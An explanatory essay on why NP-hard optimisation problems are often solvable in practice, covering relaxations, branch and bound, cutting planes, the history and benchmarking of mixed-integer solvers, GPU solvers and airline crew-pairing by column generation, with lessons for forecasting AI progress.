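# How intractable optimisation problems became solvable in practice, and what that implies for forecasting AI

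## What it means for a problem to be intractable

An optimisation problem is a search for the best choice among many permitted ones, such as the shortest delivery route or the cheapest set of duties that staffs every flight. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, classes many of these problems as intractable. Roughly, this means that nobody has a method guaranteed to find the best answer to every case in a reasonable time, and most experts think no such method exists. Companies nevertheless solve such problems every day, including airline crew scheduling.

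The theory is consistent with the practice because a hardness result proves less than the word "intractable" suggests. The size of that gap matters for forecasting AI, because a proof of intractability can tempt forecasters to expect little progress in a field.

### How running time grows

In complexity theory, a problem is a general task, and an instance is one concrete case of it. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities is a problem (the travelling salesman problem), while a particular list of 40 cities with the distances between them is an instance. Theorists judge a method by how its running time grows as instances get larger. Running time is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of the instance size n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if each added item multiplies it by a constant factor, as with 2ⁿ, which doubles each time n increases by one.

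On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, a method that needs n³ steps takes a thousandth of a second at n = 100. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 13 days at n = 50, about 37 years at n = 60 and about 40 trillion years at n = 100. A computer a thousand times faster would increase the largest n that the 2ⁿ method can handle in a given time by only about ten.

Using the line between polynomial and exponential time to separate tractable problems from intractable ones is a convention, and it sometimes misleads. A method that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to be useful, while an exponential method that needs 1.001ⁿ steps takes only about 22,000 steps when n = 10,000.

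A problem can have a huge number of candidate answers and still be tractable. The textbook formula for the determinant of an n-by-n table of numbers is a sum of n! products, which for a 20-by-20 table is about 2.4 billion billion of them. Gaussian elimination, the row-by-row method taught in a first algebra course, computes the same number in polynomial time. Changing all the minus signs in the formula to plus signs gives the permanent, which is a sum of just as many products. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of the hardest problems described below, and that nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

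### NP-hardness and the worst case

*Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (Fortnow, 2022) gives the example of an engineer at Facebook who has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs in a proposed list of 300 users, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The friends problem is in NP, but nobody knows whether it is in P.

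A reduction is a quick translation that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be reduced to it, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Problems that are NP-hard and also in NP are called NP-complete. Examples include the friends problem, deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match, and the yes-or-no form of the travelling salesman problem ("is there a tour under 1,000 kilometres?"). Finding the shortest tour is also NP-hard, since anyone who could do that quickly could also answer the yes-or-no question quickly.

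On 3 December 2026, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that whether P equals NP was still an open question. Most researchers believe the classes differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they do at 96%. It had fallen from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long one logic problem must take. It rose to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that no polynomial-size recipe of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, which settles an algebraic analogue of P versus NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow expects no proof about P and NP themselves in his lifetime, from people or machines. He also notes, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation*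 (2026), that the refutation made little difference to the travelling salesman problem, for which the best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ time.

Hardness results are conditional because researchers cannot yet prove strong limits on computation without assumptions such as P ≠ NP. The textbook chapter *The Whats and Whys of Approximation Algorithms* explains that if P ≠ NP, no method can find the best answer to an NP-hard optimisation problem in polynomial time on every instance. This does not rule out methods that accept a less than optimal answer, take longer than polynomial time, or work only on some instances.

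The most important part of this definition is that a method must solve every instance. This requirement comes from worst-case analysis, which Roughgarden's *Introduction* describes as summarising a method by its worst performance on any input of a given size. A good worst-case guarantee holds for every application, including those nobody has thought of. But one family of hard instances is enough to make a problem NP-hard, even if those instances are rare and nobody needs them solved, so NP-hardness does not indicate how common hard instances are. Theorists use the name Heuristica for a possible world in which NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Most of them doubt that we live there, but a proof that P ≠ NP would not by itself rule it out.

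A proof that P = NP might also matter less than people expect. Fortnow points out on the Computational Complexity blog that the algorithm behind it could be too slow to use, and that software can work fine on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP.

### Three flights

A small example shows how such software works. An airline has three flights, A, B and C, and each must belong to exactly one trip. A trip that joins any two flights costs 10, and a trip with a single flight costs 8. The airline wants the cheapest schedule.

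A heuristic is a method that finds good solutions quickly without guaranteeing the best. One heuristic is to keep taking the cheapest trip, which gives three single-flight trips at a total cost of 24. Another is to take the trip with the lowest cost per flight, which gives a pair for 10 and then the leftover flight for 8, a total of 18. Neither heuristic shows whether a total of 17 is possible.

One can write down and compare all four schedules for three flights, but not all the schedules for three thousand. Checking that a schedule covers every flight and costs 18 is quick, but checking that no schedule costs 17 seems to require going through all of them. The airline needs a bound, which is a number that no schedule can beat.

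It can get one from a relaxation, an easier version of the problem with some rules dropped. The rule to drop is that the airline either flies a trip or doesn't; let it fly half a trip. The problem is now a linear program, meaning the minimisation of a linear cost under linear constraints with fractional answers allowed, and linear programs are solvable in polynomial time. (Insist on whole numbers for some of the quantities and it becomes a mixed-integer program, which is NP-hard in general.) Start from three single trips at 24. Every pair replaces two singles, which cost 16, with one trip that costs 10, so it saves 6:

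cost = 24 − 6 × (number of pairs)

Each pair covers two of the three flights, so the relaxed schedule can include at most one and a half pairs. It reaches that limit by taking half of AB, half of AC and half of BC. Each flight then belongs to two half-trips, and the cost is 15.

Nobody can fly half a trip, but every real schedule is also a valid answer to the relaxed problem, so no real schedule costs less than 15. The airline has a solution at 18 and a bound at 15, and the difference between them is the optimality gap. People usually quote it as a percentage of the best solution found, here 3/18 or about 17%. Further searching can't save more than the gap, which is often all a planner wants to know. One team built a travelling salesman tour through more than two million stars that was 28,884,456 parsecs long and, according to Fortnow, within 683 parsecs of the optimum, a gap of about 0.002%.

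There are two standard ways to close what remains.

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and discards any case whose bound shows it cannot beat the best solution found so far. If the airline flies trip AB, C goes alone and the cost is 18. If it doesn't, the only pairs left are AC and BC. Both contain C, so even with fractions allowed they add up to at most one pair, and the cost is at least 24 − 6 = 18. Neither case can cost less than the schedule already found, so 18 is optimal. This instance needed only two cases, but a large one may need millions, and the number can double with each new trip the method has to split on.

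The alternative is to tighten the relaxation. Any two of the pairs share a flight, so a real schedule contains at most one pair, and we can add that limit to the linear program as a constraint. All four real schedules satisfy it, but the answer made of three halves does not, because it uses one and a half pairs. With the new constraint, the lowest fractional cost is 24 − 6 = 18. The bound now equals the cost of the solution, which completes the proof without any splitting. A constraint like this, which removes fractional answers but no whole-number ones, is called a cutting plane.

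| What the airline has | Best schedule | Bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest-trip heuristic and relaxation | 24 | 15 | 37.5% |
| Cost-per-flight heuristic and relaxation | 18 | 15 | 16.7% |
| The same, with "at most one pair" added | 18 | 18 | 0% |

For larger problems, software repeatedly solves the relaxation, looks for a valid constraint that the fractional answer violates, and adds it. Grötschel and Nešetřil (2023), in *The Mathematics of László Lovász*, describe this for the travelling salesman problem, where a standard relaxation for n cities has about 2ⁿ constraints. The software doesn't need to list them all, because a quick calculation finds one that the current answer violates or shows that there are none. They also report that Václav Chvátal and others found series of examples in which the number of added constraints needed has no useful limit. If P ≠ NP, any exact method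 of this sort must take more than polynomial time on some instances, and the practical question is whether anyone needs to solve those instances.

### Ways round a hardness result

For decades, students learned to treat a proof of NP-completeness as a reason to give up. The standard 1979 textbook, by Michael Garey and David Johnson, has a cartoon in which an employee who cannot find a fast method tells the boss that a long line of famous people can't either. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), instead teaches his students that such a proof is the place to start trying other approaches, since good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances. There are broadly four such approaches.

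The instances people need to solve may not be the worst cases. Real instances tend to have structure that a method can exploit. Fortnow goes further in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026), writing that people who don't go looking for hard problems will rarely hit one they can't solve. The big exception is cryptography, where the designer of a code picks instances because they are hard. Other settings in which an opponent chooses the instance may also produce hard ones.

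**A near-best answer may do.** An airline that can prove its schedule is within 1% of the optimum may not care about the rest. In the worst case, though, even near-best answers can be out of reach. One example is vertex cover, the problem of picking the fewest people in a network so that every friendship includes at least one of them. An easy method never picks more than twice the minimum: find a friendship with nobody picked, pick both people, and repeat. Fortnow's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) listed improving on that factor of two among the tasks that look extremely hard, based on assumptions that included the unique games conjecture, and added that nobody could be completely confident of them. An OpenAI system has since proved that conjecture, with a computer-checked proof, as Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity,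 2026). So if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can guarantee a factor better than two on every network, though it may still be possible to get within 1% of the minimum on a particular one.

**The problem can be restated.** The three-flight problem with "at most one pair" allows exactly the same schedules as the original but has a much better bound, so two descriptions of the same task can differ greatly in how hard they are for software to solve. A small change to the task itself can also make it tractable. If a planner can accept trips of at most two flights, a polynomial-time method finds the cheapest schedule for any number of flights, but allowing trips of three makes the problem NP-hard.

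Exponential growth makes a problem impractical only once an instance is large enough, and for some tasks the largest instance anyone will ever need is below that size. For example, there are 115,975 ways to group ten flights into trips of any length, and a laptop can go through them all in well under a second. For twenty flights there are about 52 trillion.

None of this lets us tell in advance which instances of an NP-hard problem can be solved in practice. Vardi (2010), writing as editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, complained of large gaps between theory and practice, and asked for a complexity theory that would explain why problems like logical satisfiability are easy as well as why they are hard. Without such a theory, people have mostly found out by building a solver and running it.

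## General-purpose solvers for integer programs

Much of what people know about which instances can be solved in practice comes from general-purpose solvers. These programs accept any linear or mixed-integer program and return the best answer they can find, together with a bound on the best possible answer. The user writes down variables, costs and constraints, and the same code runs whether they stand for flights, coal mines or hospital shifts. In the 1970s this software disappointed many users, and some gave up on it. By 2012 one solver company's customers were using its software for airline planning, forestry, sports schedules, cash machines and online dating.

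### Early codes

George Dantzig's 1947 simplex method solves a linear program (LP) by moving from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow, improving the cost as it goes. Bixby (2012) reports in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* that the first serious instance, a search for the cheapest adequate diet, had 77 variables and took 120 person-days of work. In 1953 a card-fed calculator solved a similar problem in about eight hours, much of it spent feeding in cards by hand. Bixby himself developed the CPLEX solver in the 1980s and co-founded its rival Gurobi in 2008.

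In the mid-1960s Martin Beale and R. E. Small added branch and bound to a commercial LP code so that it could solve integer programs. British Petroleum used it to plan refinery investments, and Britain's National Coal Board used it to choose mines for closure. Better codes followed around 1970, but they didn't meet the expectations that came with them. In the slides for his talk *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby (2017) recalls that applications took three or four years to build, LPs were hard to solve, and mixed-integer programming (MIP) was "a disaster".

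For about 25 years after that, commercial MIP codes barely changed in kind. LP software still had a great deal of room to improve in the mid-1980s, although the general view was that it had gone about as far as it could. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a practical method that cuts through the interior of the allowed region instead of following its edges, and the competition pushed developers to improve both kinds of code. Bixby took the fastest of three LP methods on each model and found that CPLEX became about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004 through better algorithms alone. Faster machines contributed a factor of about 1,600.

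Bixby's slides include a production-planning model with 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002 he started the 1988 version of CPLEX on it, and the run took 29.8 days. The 2003 version took 59.1 seconds on the same type of computer.

### What a solver does

*An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the five stages a modern MIP solver works through.

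A solver starts with presolve, which removes redundant constraints and variables and tightens the limits on the rest. This can decide whether a model is solvable at all. One customer model in the Bixby slides had only 51 whole-number variables and 44 constraints, yet branch and bound ran for 1.4 days and examined 32 million cases without improving either the best solution or the bound. A toy version shows why. The problem is to maximise x + y, where x and y are whole numbers, positive or negative, and 2x + 2y ≤ 1. The relaxation gives x + y = ½. However many times branch and bound splits on x and y, there is always a case left in which one variable has gone up, the other has gone down, and the total is still ½, so the search never ends. Presolve halves the constraint to x + y ≤ ½. Because x + y must be a whole number, presolve can then lower the limit to 0, which settles the problem before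 any search begins.

The solver then solves the root relaxation, which is the relaxation of the whole model before any splitting. Solvers include several LP methods and may run them in parallel, because none is always fastest. This stage is usually quick, but Bixby estimates that solvers get stuck on the LPs in about 2% of real MIPs. For one scheduling model, the root relaxation took 18 hours, and after 92 days the solver had a solution with a gap of 3.7%.

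The solver then adds cutting planes. The "at most one pair" constraint in the three-flight example is a clique cut, which a solver can find by checking which variables rule each other out, without knowing anything about flights. Another family of cuts, which Ralph Gomory devised around 1960, generalises the rounding trick in the toy model by combining constraints and then using the fact that certain quantities must be whole numbers. Huang and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment that switched off one family of cuts at a time. Performance suffered most without Gomory's cuts, the oldest family.

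Meanwhile, heuristics look for whole-number solutions. The simplest ones round the relaxation's fractional answer. A more elaborate one fixes every variable that has the same value in that answer and in the best solution so far, then solves the much smaller program that is left. A good early solution is useful to the planner and lets the solver discard more cases later.

The remaining stage is tree search, which is branch and bound with all the earlier stages available again at each case, or node. The choice of variable to split on has a large effect on the size of the tree. Strong branching tests several candidates by solving the LPs that each would create, which is accurate but slow. A faster rule uses a record of how far the bound moved when the solver previously split on each variable. Most solvers now use strong branching near the top of the tree and the record lower down.

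The stages make one another more effective. Bixby gives the example of a supply-chain model that CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, solved in 3,466 seconds after 489,870 nodes. CPLEX 11, from 2007, added 215 cuts and solved it in 0.63 seconds and 12 nodes. The planners had already simplified this model by fixing some decisions, because the full model could not be solved at the time. Later software solved the full model in about 100 seconds and found a solution 20% better.

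### The jump of 1998

In late 2007 Bixby tested every CPLEX release that could handle integer programs, twelve versions from 1.2 (1991) to 11 (2007). He recompiled them all for identical machines, so that any speedup came from software, and ran each on 1,892 models that he and others had collected from industry and universities over almost twenty years. Each run had a limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. For each pair of consecutive versions, he took every model that at least one of the two had solved, divided the older version's time by the newer one's (counting a failure as 30,000 seconds), and calculated the geometric mean of the ratios. Multiplying the eleven means gave a total speedup of more than 29,000 times from 1991 to 2007.

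CPLEX 3.0 was nearly 5.5 times faster than its predecessor. Bixby attributes this to a mature version of the dual simplex method, which solvers use to re-solve an LP relaxation after adding a constraint or splitting a case. The largest speedup came in 1998, when CPLEX 6.5 was more than ten times faster than 6.0.

The 1998 improvement came from ideas that had accumulated over some thirty years, rather than from a new theoretical discovery. Commercial codes had used almost none of them. Researchers had applied cutting planes to the travelling salesman problem as early as 1954. In 1983 Harlan Crowder, Ellis Johnson and Manfred Padberg added cuts and presolve to IBM's commercial code, and it solved real models that had looked intractable. Tony Van Roy and Laurence Wolsey did the same with another commercial code in 1987. The products on sale still didn't adopt these ideas, and got faster only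 because machines and LP methods did. For version 6.5 the CPLEX developers set out to build in as many of the published ideas as they could. Bixby lists the features of the new generation of codes, including nine families of cuts, twelve heuristics to try at the root, many small presolve rules, and ways of choosing variables that came out of travelling salesman research.

The dual simplex method had matured four years earlier, which probably mattered because cuts only help if the solver can re-solve the LP quickly after adding them. The ideas also worked better together, because a presolve step that removes some variables allows another step to remove more. Testing the ideas one at a time would therefore have led to an underestimate of their combined improvement.

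According to Bixby, 1998 was arguably the first time a solver on default settings could handle a large share of non-trivial real instances. He suggests that any top researcher asked beforehand would have said this was impossible. He is speaking from memory, had a stake in the result, and cites no forecasts from the time. But his account fits with the earlier mistake about LP, and in this case the experts had written the papers that the developers used.

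### Algorithms, hardware and the unsolvable

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, repeated the exercise for the next two decades with several companies' solvers. For each instance, they compared the fastest solver from around 2001 with the fastest from around 2020 on the same modern computer. To measure the effect of hardware separately, they ran old code on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and the new machine.

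Hardware became about 20 times faster. On instances that both generations of solvers could solve within 24 hours, algorithms became about nine times faster for LPs and 50 times faster for MIPs. The combined speedup for MIPs is about a thousand, so a run that took fifteen minutes now takes under a second.

The averages leave out the largest change, which was on problems that no old solver could solve within 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The test instances came from MIPLIB, a public library of real-world integer programs that Bixby and two colleagues started in 1992. The benchmark set in its 2017 edition has 240 instances, and 149 of them were in this group. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on these 149, and less than an hour on all but two.

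Koch and colleagues describe how an instance typically progresses. It first goes from unsolvable to solved, almost always because of better algorithms. Algorithms and hardware then both speed it up until it counts as easy, after which any gains come mostly from hardware. Their data show why faster machines seldom manage the first step. Raising the old solvers' time limit from two hours to 24 let them solve only 14 more instances. If the number of nodes in the search tree grows exponentially, a machine 20 times faster doesn't get much further, whereas better algorithms shrink the tree. One instance needed 28,354 nodes and more than 32 hours with the old software on the Pentium. The new software on the new machine solved it at the root node in 2.67 seconds.

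The count of 149 makes the new solvers look somewhat better than they are. MIPLIB's maintainers chose a challenging set of 240 instances, each of which at least one solver of the day could solve, and developers have since tuned their products on it. Another bias works in the opposite direction. People tend to build models that current solvers can handle, so collections contain few of the models that those solvers would have failed to solve.

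### Why one comparison gives 68 and another 29,000

Andrea Lodi also compared CPLEX 1.2 with CPLEX 11, on 1,734 models, and found a geometric mean speed-up of 67.9, according to Koch and colleagues. Bixby's test of the same two versions gave a speed-up of 29,000, and both figures can be correct.

| Comparison | How the times were combined | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.2 and 11, Bixby | Each version against the next, results multiplied | over 29,000 |
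| CPLEX 1.2 and 11, Lodi | First against last | 67.9 |
| Solvers of about 2001 and 2020, Koch and colleagues | Only instances that both solved | about 50 |
| The same, MIPLIB 2017 | Failures count as the 1-hour limit | 37 |
| The same, MIPLIB 2017 | Failures count as the 24-hour limit | 335 |
| The same, MIPLIB 2017 | Failures count as 100 times the 24-hour limit | 8,125 |

The difference between the first two rows comes from the models that drop out of Bixby's chain. Suppose three solver versions, A, B and C, are run on two models with a time limit of 10,000 seconds. A solves the first model in 1,000 seconds, while B and C each take 10 seconds. Only C solves the second model, in 100 seconds.

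Comparing A with C directly gives a ratio of 100 for each model (1,000/10 and 10,000/100), so the mean is 100. In the chained comparison, the step from A to B excludes the second model, because neither version solved it, which leaves the first model's ratio of 100. The step from B to C has ratios of 1 and 100, with a geometric mean of 10, so the two steps multiply to 1,000. If the first step had included the second model with a ratio of 1, its mean would have been 10, and the chain would have matched the direct comparison.

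Which number is more accurate depends on a run that nobody timed. If B was also 100 times faster than A on the second model, the chained figure is right. If B was no faster, the direct figure may be right. The chain therefore assumes that models neither version could solve sped up as much as the ones they could. The direct comparison counts an old solver that would have needed centuries as finishing at the time limit, so its result is closer to a lower limit on the speedup. Such timeouts are common. CPLEX 1.2 solved 15.0% of 1,852 models within 30,000 seconds, and CPLEX 11 solved 67.1%.

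Measured speed-ups also depend on which models are tested. A study of CPLEX releases from 1997 to 2002, which Koch and colleagues summarise, found an average speed-up of about 12, but 528 on the instances that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. A test set with many easy models will therefore show much less progress than one made up of models that used to be hard. Bixby removed 559 easy models from his library before testing. In 2012 he gave the gain from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 as a factor of 16.2, but in 2017 he gave it as 9.3.

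For forecasting progress, the share of instances that a solver can finish within a stated time is more useful than any of these factors. Koch and colleagues largely agree, and prefer to report the factor of 50 and the newly solvable instances separately.

### Solvers on graphics processors

As late as 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors (GPUs), chips with thousands of cores that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. Developers avoided them because the established LP methods spend most of their time on sparse tables, in which nearly every entry is zero, and GPUs handle these badly. They also avoided them because every node in a tree search needs a different computation.

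A different kind of LP method gets round the first obstacle. It keeps two lists, a candidate plan x and a price y for each constraint, and adjusts them in turn. For the problem of minimising c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0, one round is:

x_new = max(0, x − τ(c − Aᵀy))

y_new = max(0, y + σ(b − A(2x_new − x)))

The first line moves the plan towards lower cost at the current prices, and the second raises the price of constraints that the plan violates. The numbers τ and σ set the step sizes. Each round needs little more than two matrix-vector multiplications, which a GPU does well, while the older methods must solve a system of equations at every step. The new method may need very many rounds, though, and its answers are less precise. Huang and colleagues put the usual tolerance at around one part in ten thousand.

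Hans Mittelmann, who runs the field's best-known public tests at Arizona State University, has tracked how much GPUs help. His slides, *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann 2019, extended to March 2026), report results on 65 LPs. The best code on an ordinary processor, the Chinese commercial solver COPT, averaged 25.3 seconds and solved all 65. COPT's GPU version averaged 21.2 seconds on an Nvidia H100 and 15.1 on the newer B200, and solved 64. The gain is modest on typical LPs, but GPUs look more valuable on giant ones. Between them, four GPU codes solved eleven of twelve LPs with 6 million to 250 million variables, none in more than 42 minutes, although no single code solved more than eight.

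Progress on the second obstacle is more uneven. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) describes solving many related LPs at once on a GPU, for use inside an integer solver. One batch took 213 seconds with simplex on 28 processor cores and 0.2 seconds on the GPU. The median speedup over eleven instances was about 15-fold, but the GPU was slower on two of them.

GPUs have helped most with heuristics, which look for good solutions without proving them optimal. *GPU-Accelerated Primal Heuristics for Mixed Integer Programming* (Çördük, Sielski and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) describes heuristics that found feasible solutions to 221 MIPLIB benchmark instances, with an average objective gap of 22%. Such heuristics were the theme of the field's annual programming competition in 2026, which a team from the Zuse Institute Berlin won (ZIB, 2026).

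The software company GAMS runs an ongoing test of solvers, reported in *Expanding the Focus* (2026), that allows ten minutes for each of 233 MIPLIB instances. In the October 2026 round, Nvidia's open-source solver cuOpt found solutions to 232 instances but proved only 86 optimal. HiGHS, an open-source solver that runs on ordinary processors, found solutions to 217 and proved 128 optimal. Taking the best of three commercial solvers on each instance gives 232 solutions and 212 proofs of optimality.

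GAMS also scores how quickly solvers find good solutions, by averaging the distance from the optimum over the ten minutes, with a penalty while there is no solution. Between the March and October rounds, cuOpt's score on the same type of chip improved about tenfold, from 0.0887 to 0.0088, which is better than the three commercial solvers' average of 0.0122. This seven-month gain is comparable to the jump of 1998, but it is only in finding solutions. cuOpt is still much weaker at proving that solutions are optimal.

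### Public tests and what is still unsolved

Paid solvers are still well ahead of free ones at finding the best answer and proving that it is the best. In Mittelmann's latest run of the 240 MIPLIB instances, with two hours for each, the paid solver COPT solved 219, while the open-source solvers HiGHS and SCIP solved 162 and 136. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, a snapshot from January 2026, shows that the tested solvers together solved 93% of the set.

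The leading American and European products are missing from these tables. According to Mittelmann, Gurobi presented results on 99 of the 240 instances at a 2018 conference as though they were his benchmark, claiming to be 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress. Gurobi apologised, but the owners of CPLEX and Xpress had their results removed. *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* records that Gurobi left in August 2024 and Alibaba's MindOpt followed in December. Gurobi said it left because many test sets are small and over-tuned solvers are hard to detect, particularly now that developers use machine learning for tuning. In 2023 it had solved 227 of the 240 instances, on a different computer, so the public tables probably understate what the best solvers can do.

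The worry about tuning has some basis. Reordering a model's rows and columns doesn't change the mathematical problem, but it can greatly change a solver's running time, so Mittelmann shuffles the instances. When he reshuffled them after a conference in late 2025, the average time for Huawei's OptVerse rose from 117 seconds to 173, and the number of instances it solved fell from 218 to 210. COPT, in its newest version, improved over the same period. Over-tuning would produce a decline like OptVerse's, but a single reshuffle can't establish that as the cause.

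The benchmark set contains only instances that some solver has already solved. MIPLIB's larger collection also includes unsolved ones, and sorts instances into easy (an ordinary solver on a desktop machine finishes within an hour), hard (solved, but only with longer runs or special methods) and open. The 2017 edition had more than 300 open instances when it came out (MIPLIB, 2018). The list of open instances, a text file with one name per line, has since shrunk by about a third, according to the MIPLIB download page, which suggests that a little over 200 are left. Instances move from hard to easy in batches, as the maintainers retest them with new software. Thirty changed category in a single update in January 2026, and another thirty in one update in 2024. One of the 2024 group had still taken the best solvers more than six hours in the tests by Koch and colleagues.

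When Koch and colleagues wrote, five instances in the 2003 edition of MIPLIB still had no proof of optimality despite substantial efforts. One of them, protfold, comes from protein folding. For others, people keep finding better solutions without proving that any is the best. The MIPLIB change log shows the lowest known objective value for one of the five, t1717, falling from 174,253 to 158,260 over several updates, a drop of about 9%. For another, dano3mip, it fell by only half a percent. The log also records that supportcase22, which the library had listed as having no solution, turned out to have one.

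## Airline scheduling

A general-purpose solver needs a model written out in full. For airline crew scheduling this can be impossible, because a single fleet's timetable may allow a hundred trillion different crew trips, each a variable in the model. Large airlines have nevertheless had near-optimal crew schedules since the 1990s, using methods that generate only the trips that could lower the cost. These methods can run for hours because the schedules are made in advance. When a storm disrupts a schedule, the airline needs a new one in minutes, which has proved much harder to produce.

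### From timetable to roster

Airline planning is too large to treat as one problem, so airlines split it into stages and pass each stage's answer to the next. *Airline Crew Scheduling* (Gopalakrishnan and Johnson, 2005) describes five stages. Planners first fix the timetable and then choose a type of aircraft for each flight. Aircraft routing links the flights into routes for individual planes, so that each plane regularly reaches an airport where it can be maintained. Crew pairing links the same flights into trips for crews, called pairings, which last from one day to four or five and start and end at the crew's home base. Finally, rostering assigns the pairings to individual crew members, who at many airlines bid for them in order of seniority.

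Researchers have given most attention to crew pairing, because crews are an airline's largest cost after fuel and this stage determines most of the avoidable part. Work rules and pay formulas make the problem awkward. *Column Generation and the Airline Crew Pairing Problem* (Anbil, Forrest and Pulleyblank, 1998) lists some of the rules at a major American carrier. A pairing could last at most four working days, with no more than eight hours of flying in each, and a crew needed 40 minutes between flights. Some rules depended on others. For example, the airline could cut a nine-hour rest to eight and a half hours only if the next rest lasted at least ten and a half. A typical contract pays the largest of three amounts: a guaranteed minimum for each working day, a fraction of the time away from base, and the total of the daily pay. The cost of a pairing is therefore not the sum of the costs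 of its flights.

The mathematics can hide all of this inside a list. Suppose that the airline has every legal pairing j and its cost cⱼ, and let xⱼ be 1 if the airline uses pairing j and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then:

minimise Σ cⱼxⱼ over all legal pairings j

subject to: for each flight i, the xⱼ of the pairings that contain flight i add up to 1

xⱼ = 0 or 1 for every j

This is the set partitioning problem, because the chosen pairings must divide the flights into non-overlapping groups. It is NP-hard, and the three-flight problem is a tiny instance of it.

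Gopalakrishnan and Johnson give a slightly larger instance, with six daily flights between a base and two other cities. They measure the cost of a pairing as the hours a crew spends away from base without flying, and their simplified rules allow six pairings.

| Flights in the pairing | Hours away from base | Hours flying | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, night, 2 | 36 | 10 | 26 |
| 1, night, 5, 4 | 31 | 11 | 20 |
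| 3, 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 3, night, 4 | 32 | 6 | 26 |
| 3, 6, night, 5, 4 | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| 3, night, 6, 2 | 37 | 11 | 26 |

Choosing cheap pairings one at a time fails even in this small example. The pairing that covers flights 3 and 4 in one day costs only 2, but choosing it leaves flights 5 and 6 without a crew, because they appear only in pairings that also use flight 3 or 4. Only two sets of pairings cover every flight exactly once (the first and fifth rows, or the second and sixth), and both cost 46.

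The list of pairings grows very fast with real timetables, as the counts by Anbil and colleagues show.

| Fleet | Flights | Longest pairing | Legal one-day duties | Legal pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, 757 | 251 | 3 days | 7,000 | 1 million |
| American, S80 | 1,152 | 3 days | 690,000 | 48 billion |
| United, 737 | 773 | 4 days | 568,000 | 100 trillion |
| US Airways, DC9 | 478 | 4 days | 562,000 | 105 trillion |

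A computer that listed a million pairings a second would need about three years to list all the pairings for United's 737s. The number of pairings depends less on the number of flights than on how long a pairing may last and how many connections each airport offers. US airlines route passengers through hubs, where many planes land around the same time and then leave around the same time, so an arriving crew has many possible next flights.

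### Creating only the pairings that pay

United's schedule has 773 flights, so it can use at most 773 of its hundred trillion pairings, and nearly all the variables end up at zero. Column generation (so called because each pairing is a column in the table of flights and pairings) takes advantage of this by starting with a small set of pairings that covers every flight, even if expensively, and solving the relaxation using only those.

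The solution gives each flight a price, which is its share of the relaxed schedule's total cost. No pairing in the current set costs less than the combined prices of its flights. A pairing outside the set might, and adding it could then make the schedule cheaper. So the method finds such a pairing, adds it, solves the relaxation again to get new prices, and repeats until no such pairing remains.

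In the three-flight problem, a single flight costs 8 and any pair costs 10. Starting from the three single flights, column generation could run like this:

| Round | Pairings in the set | Relaxed cost | Prices of A, B, C | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 24 | 8, 8, 8 | AB (costs 10, flights priced at 16) |
| 2 | A, B, C, AB | 18 | 5, 5, 8 | AC and BC (cost 10, flights priced at 13) |
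| 3 | A, B, C, AB, AC, BC | 15 | 5, 5, 5 | nothing |

The final 15 equals the bound from the full relaxation. In a problem this small, the method ends up creating every pairing, but in a large one it creates only a tiny fraction of them.

The method finds missing pairings by searching a network, because comparing each one with the prices would mean listing them all again. Each one-day duty is a link, each overnight rest is another, and a route from a base back to the same base is a pairing. A route's length is the pairing's cost minus the prices of its flights, so any pairing with a negative length is worth adding, and a shortest-path search finds the best one. Anbil and colleagues credit the idea to the French researcher Michel Minoux, who observed in 1984 that the number of one-day duties stays manageable. The network for United's 737s needs 568,000 duties, but it contains a hundred trillion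 routes. If the shortest route does not have a negative length, this proves that no legal pairing could improve the relaxation, including those never created.

The real search is harder than an ordinary shortest-path problem because it has to keep several running totals for pay and rest, and the shortest route may break a rule. Shortest-path problems with such side conditions are also NP-hard in the worst case. Anbil and colleagues build pairings one duty at a time. At each step they calculate a lower bound on the cost of completing the pairing, and abandon it if the bound is too high.

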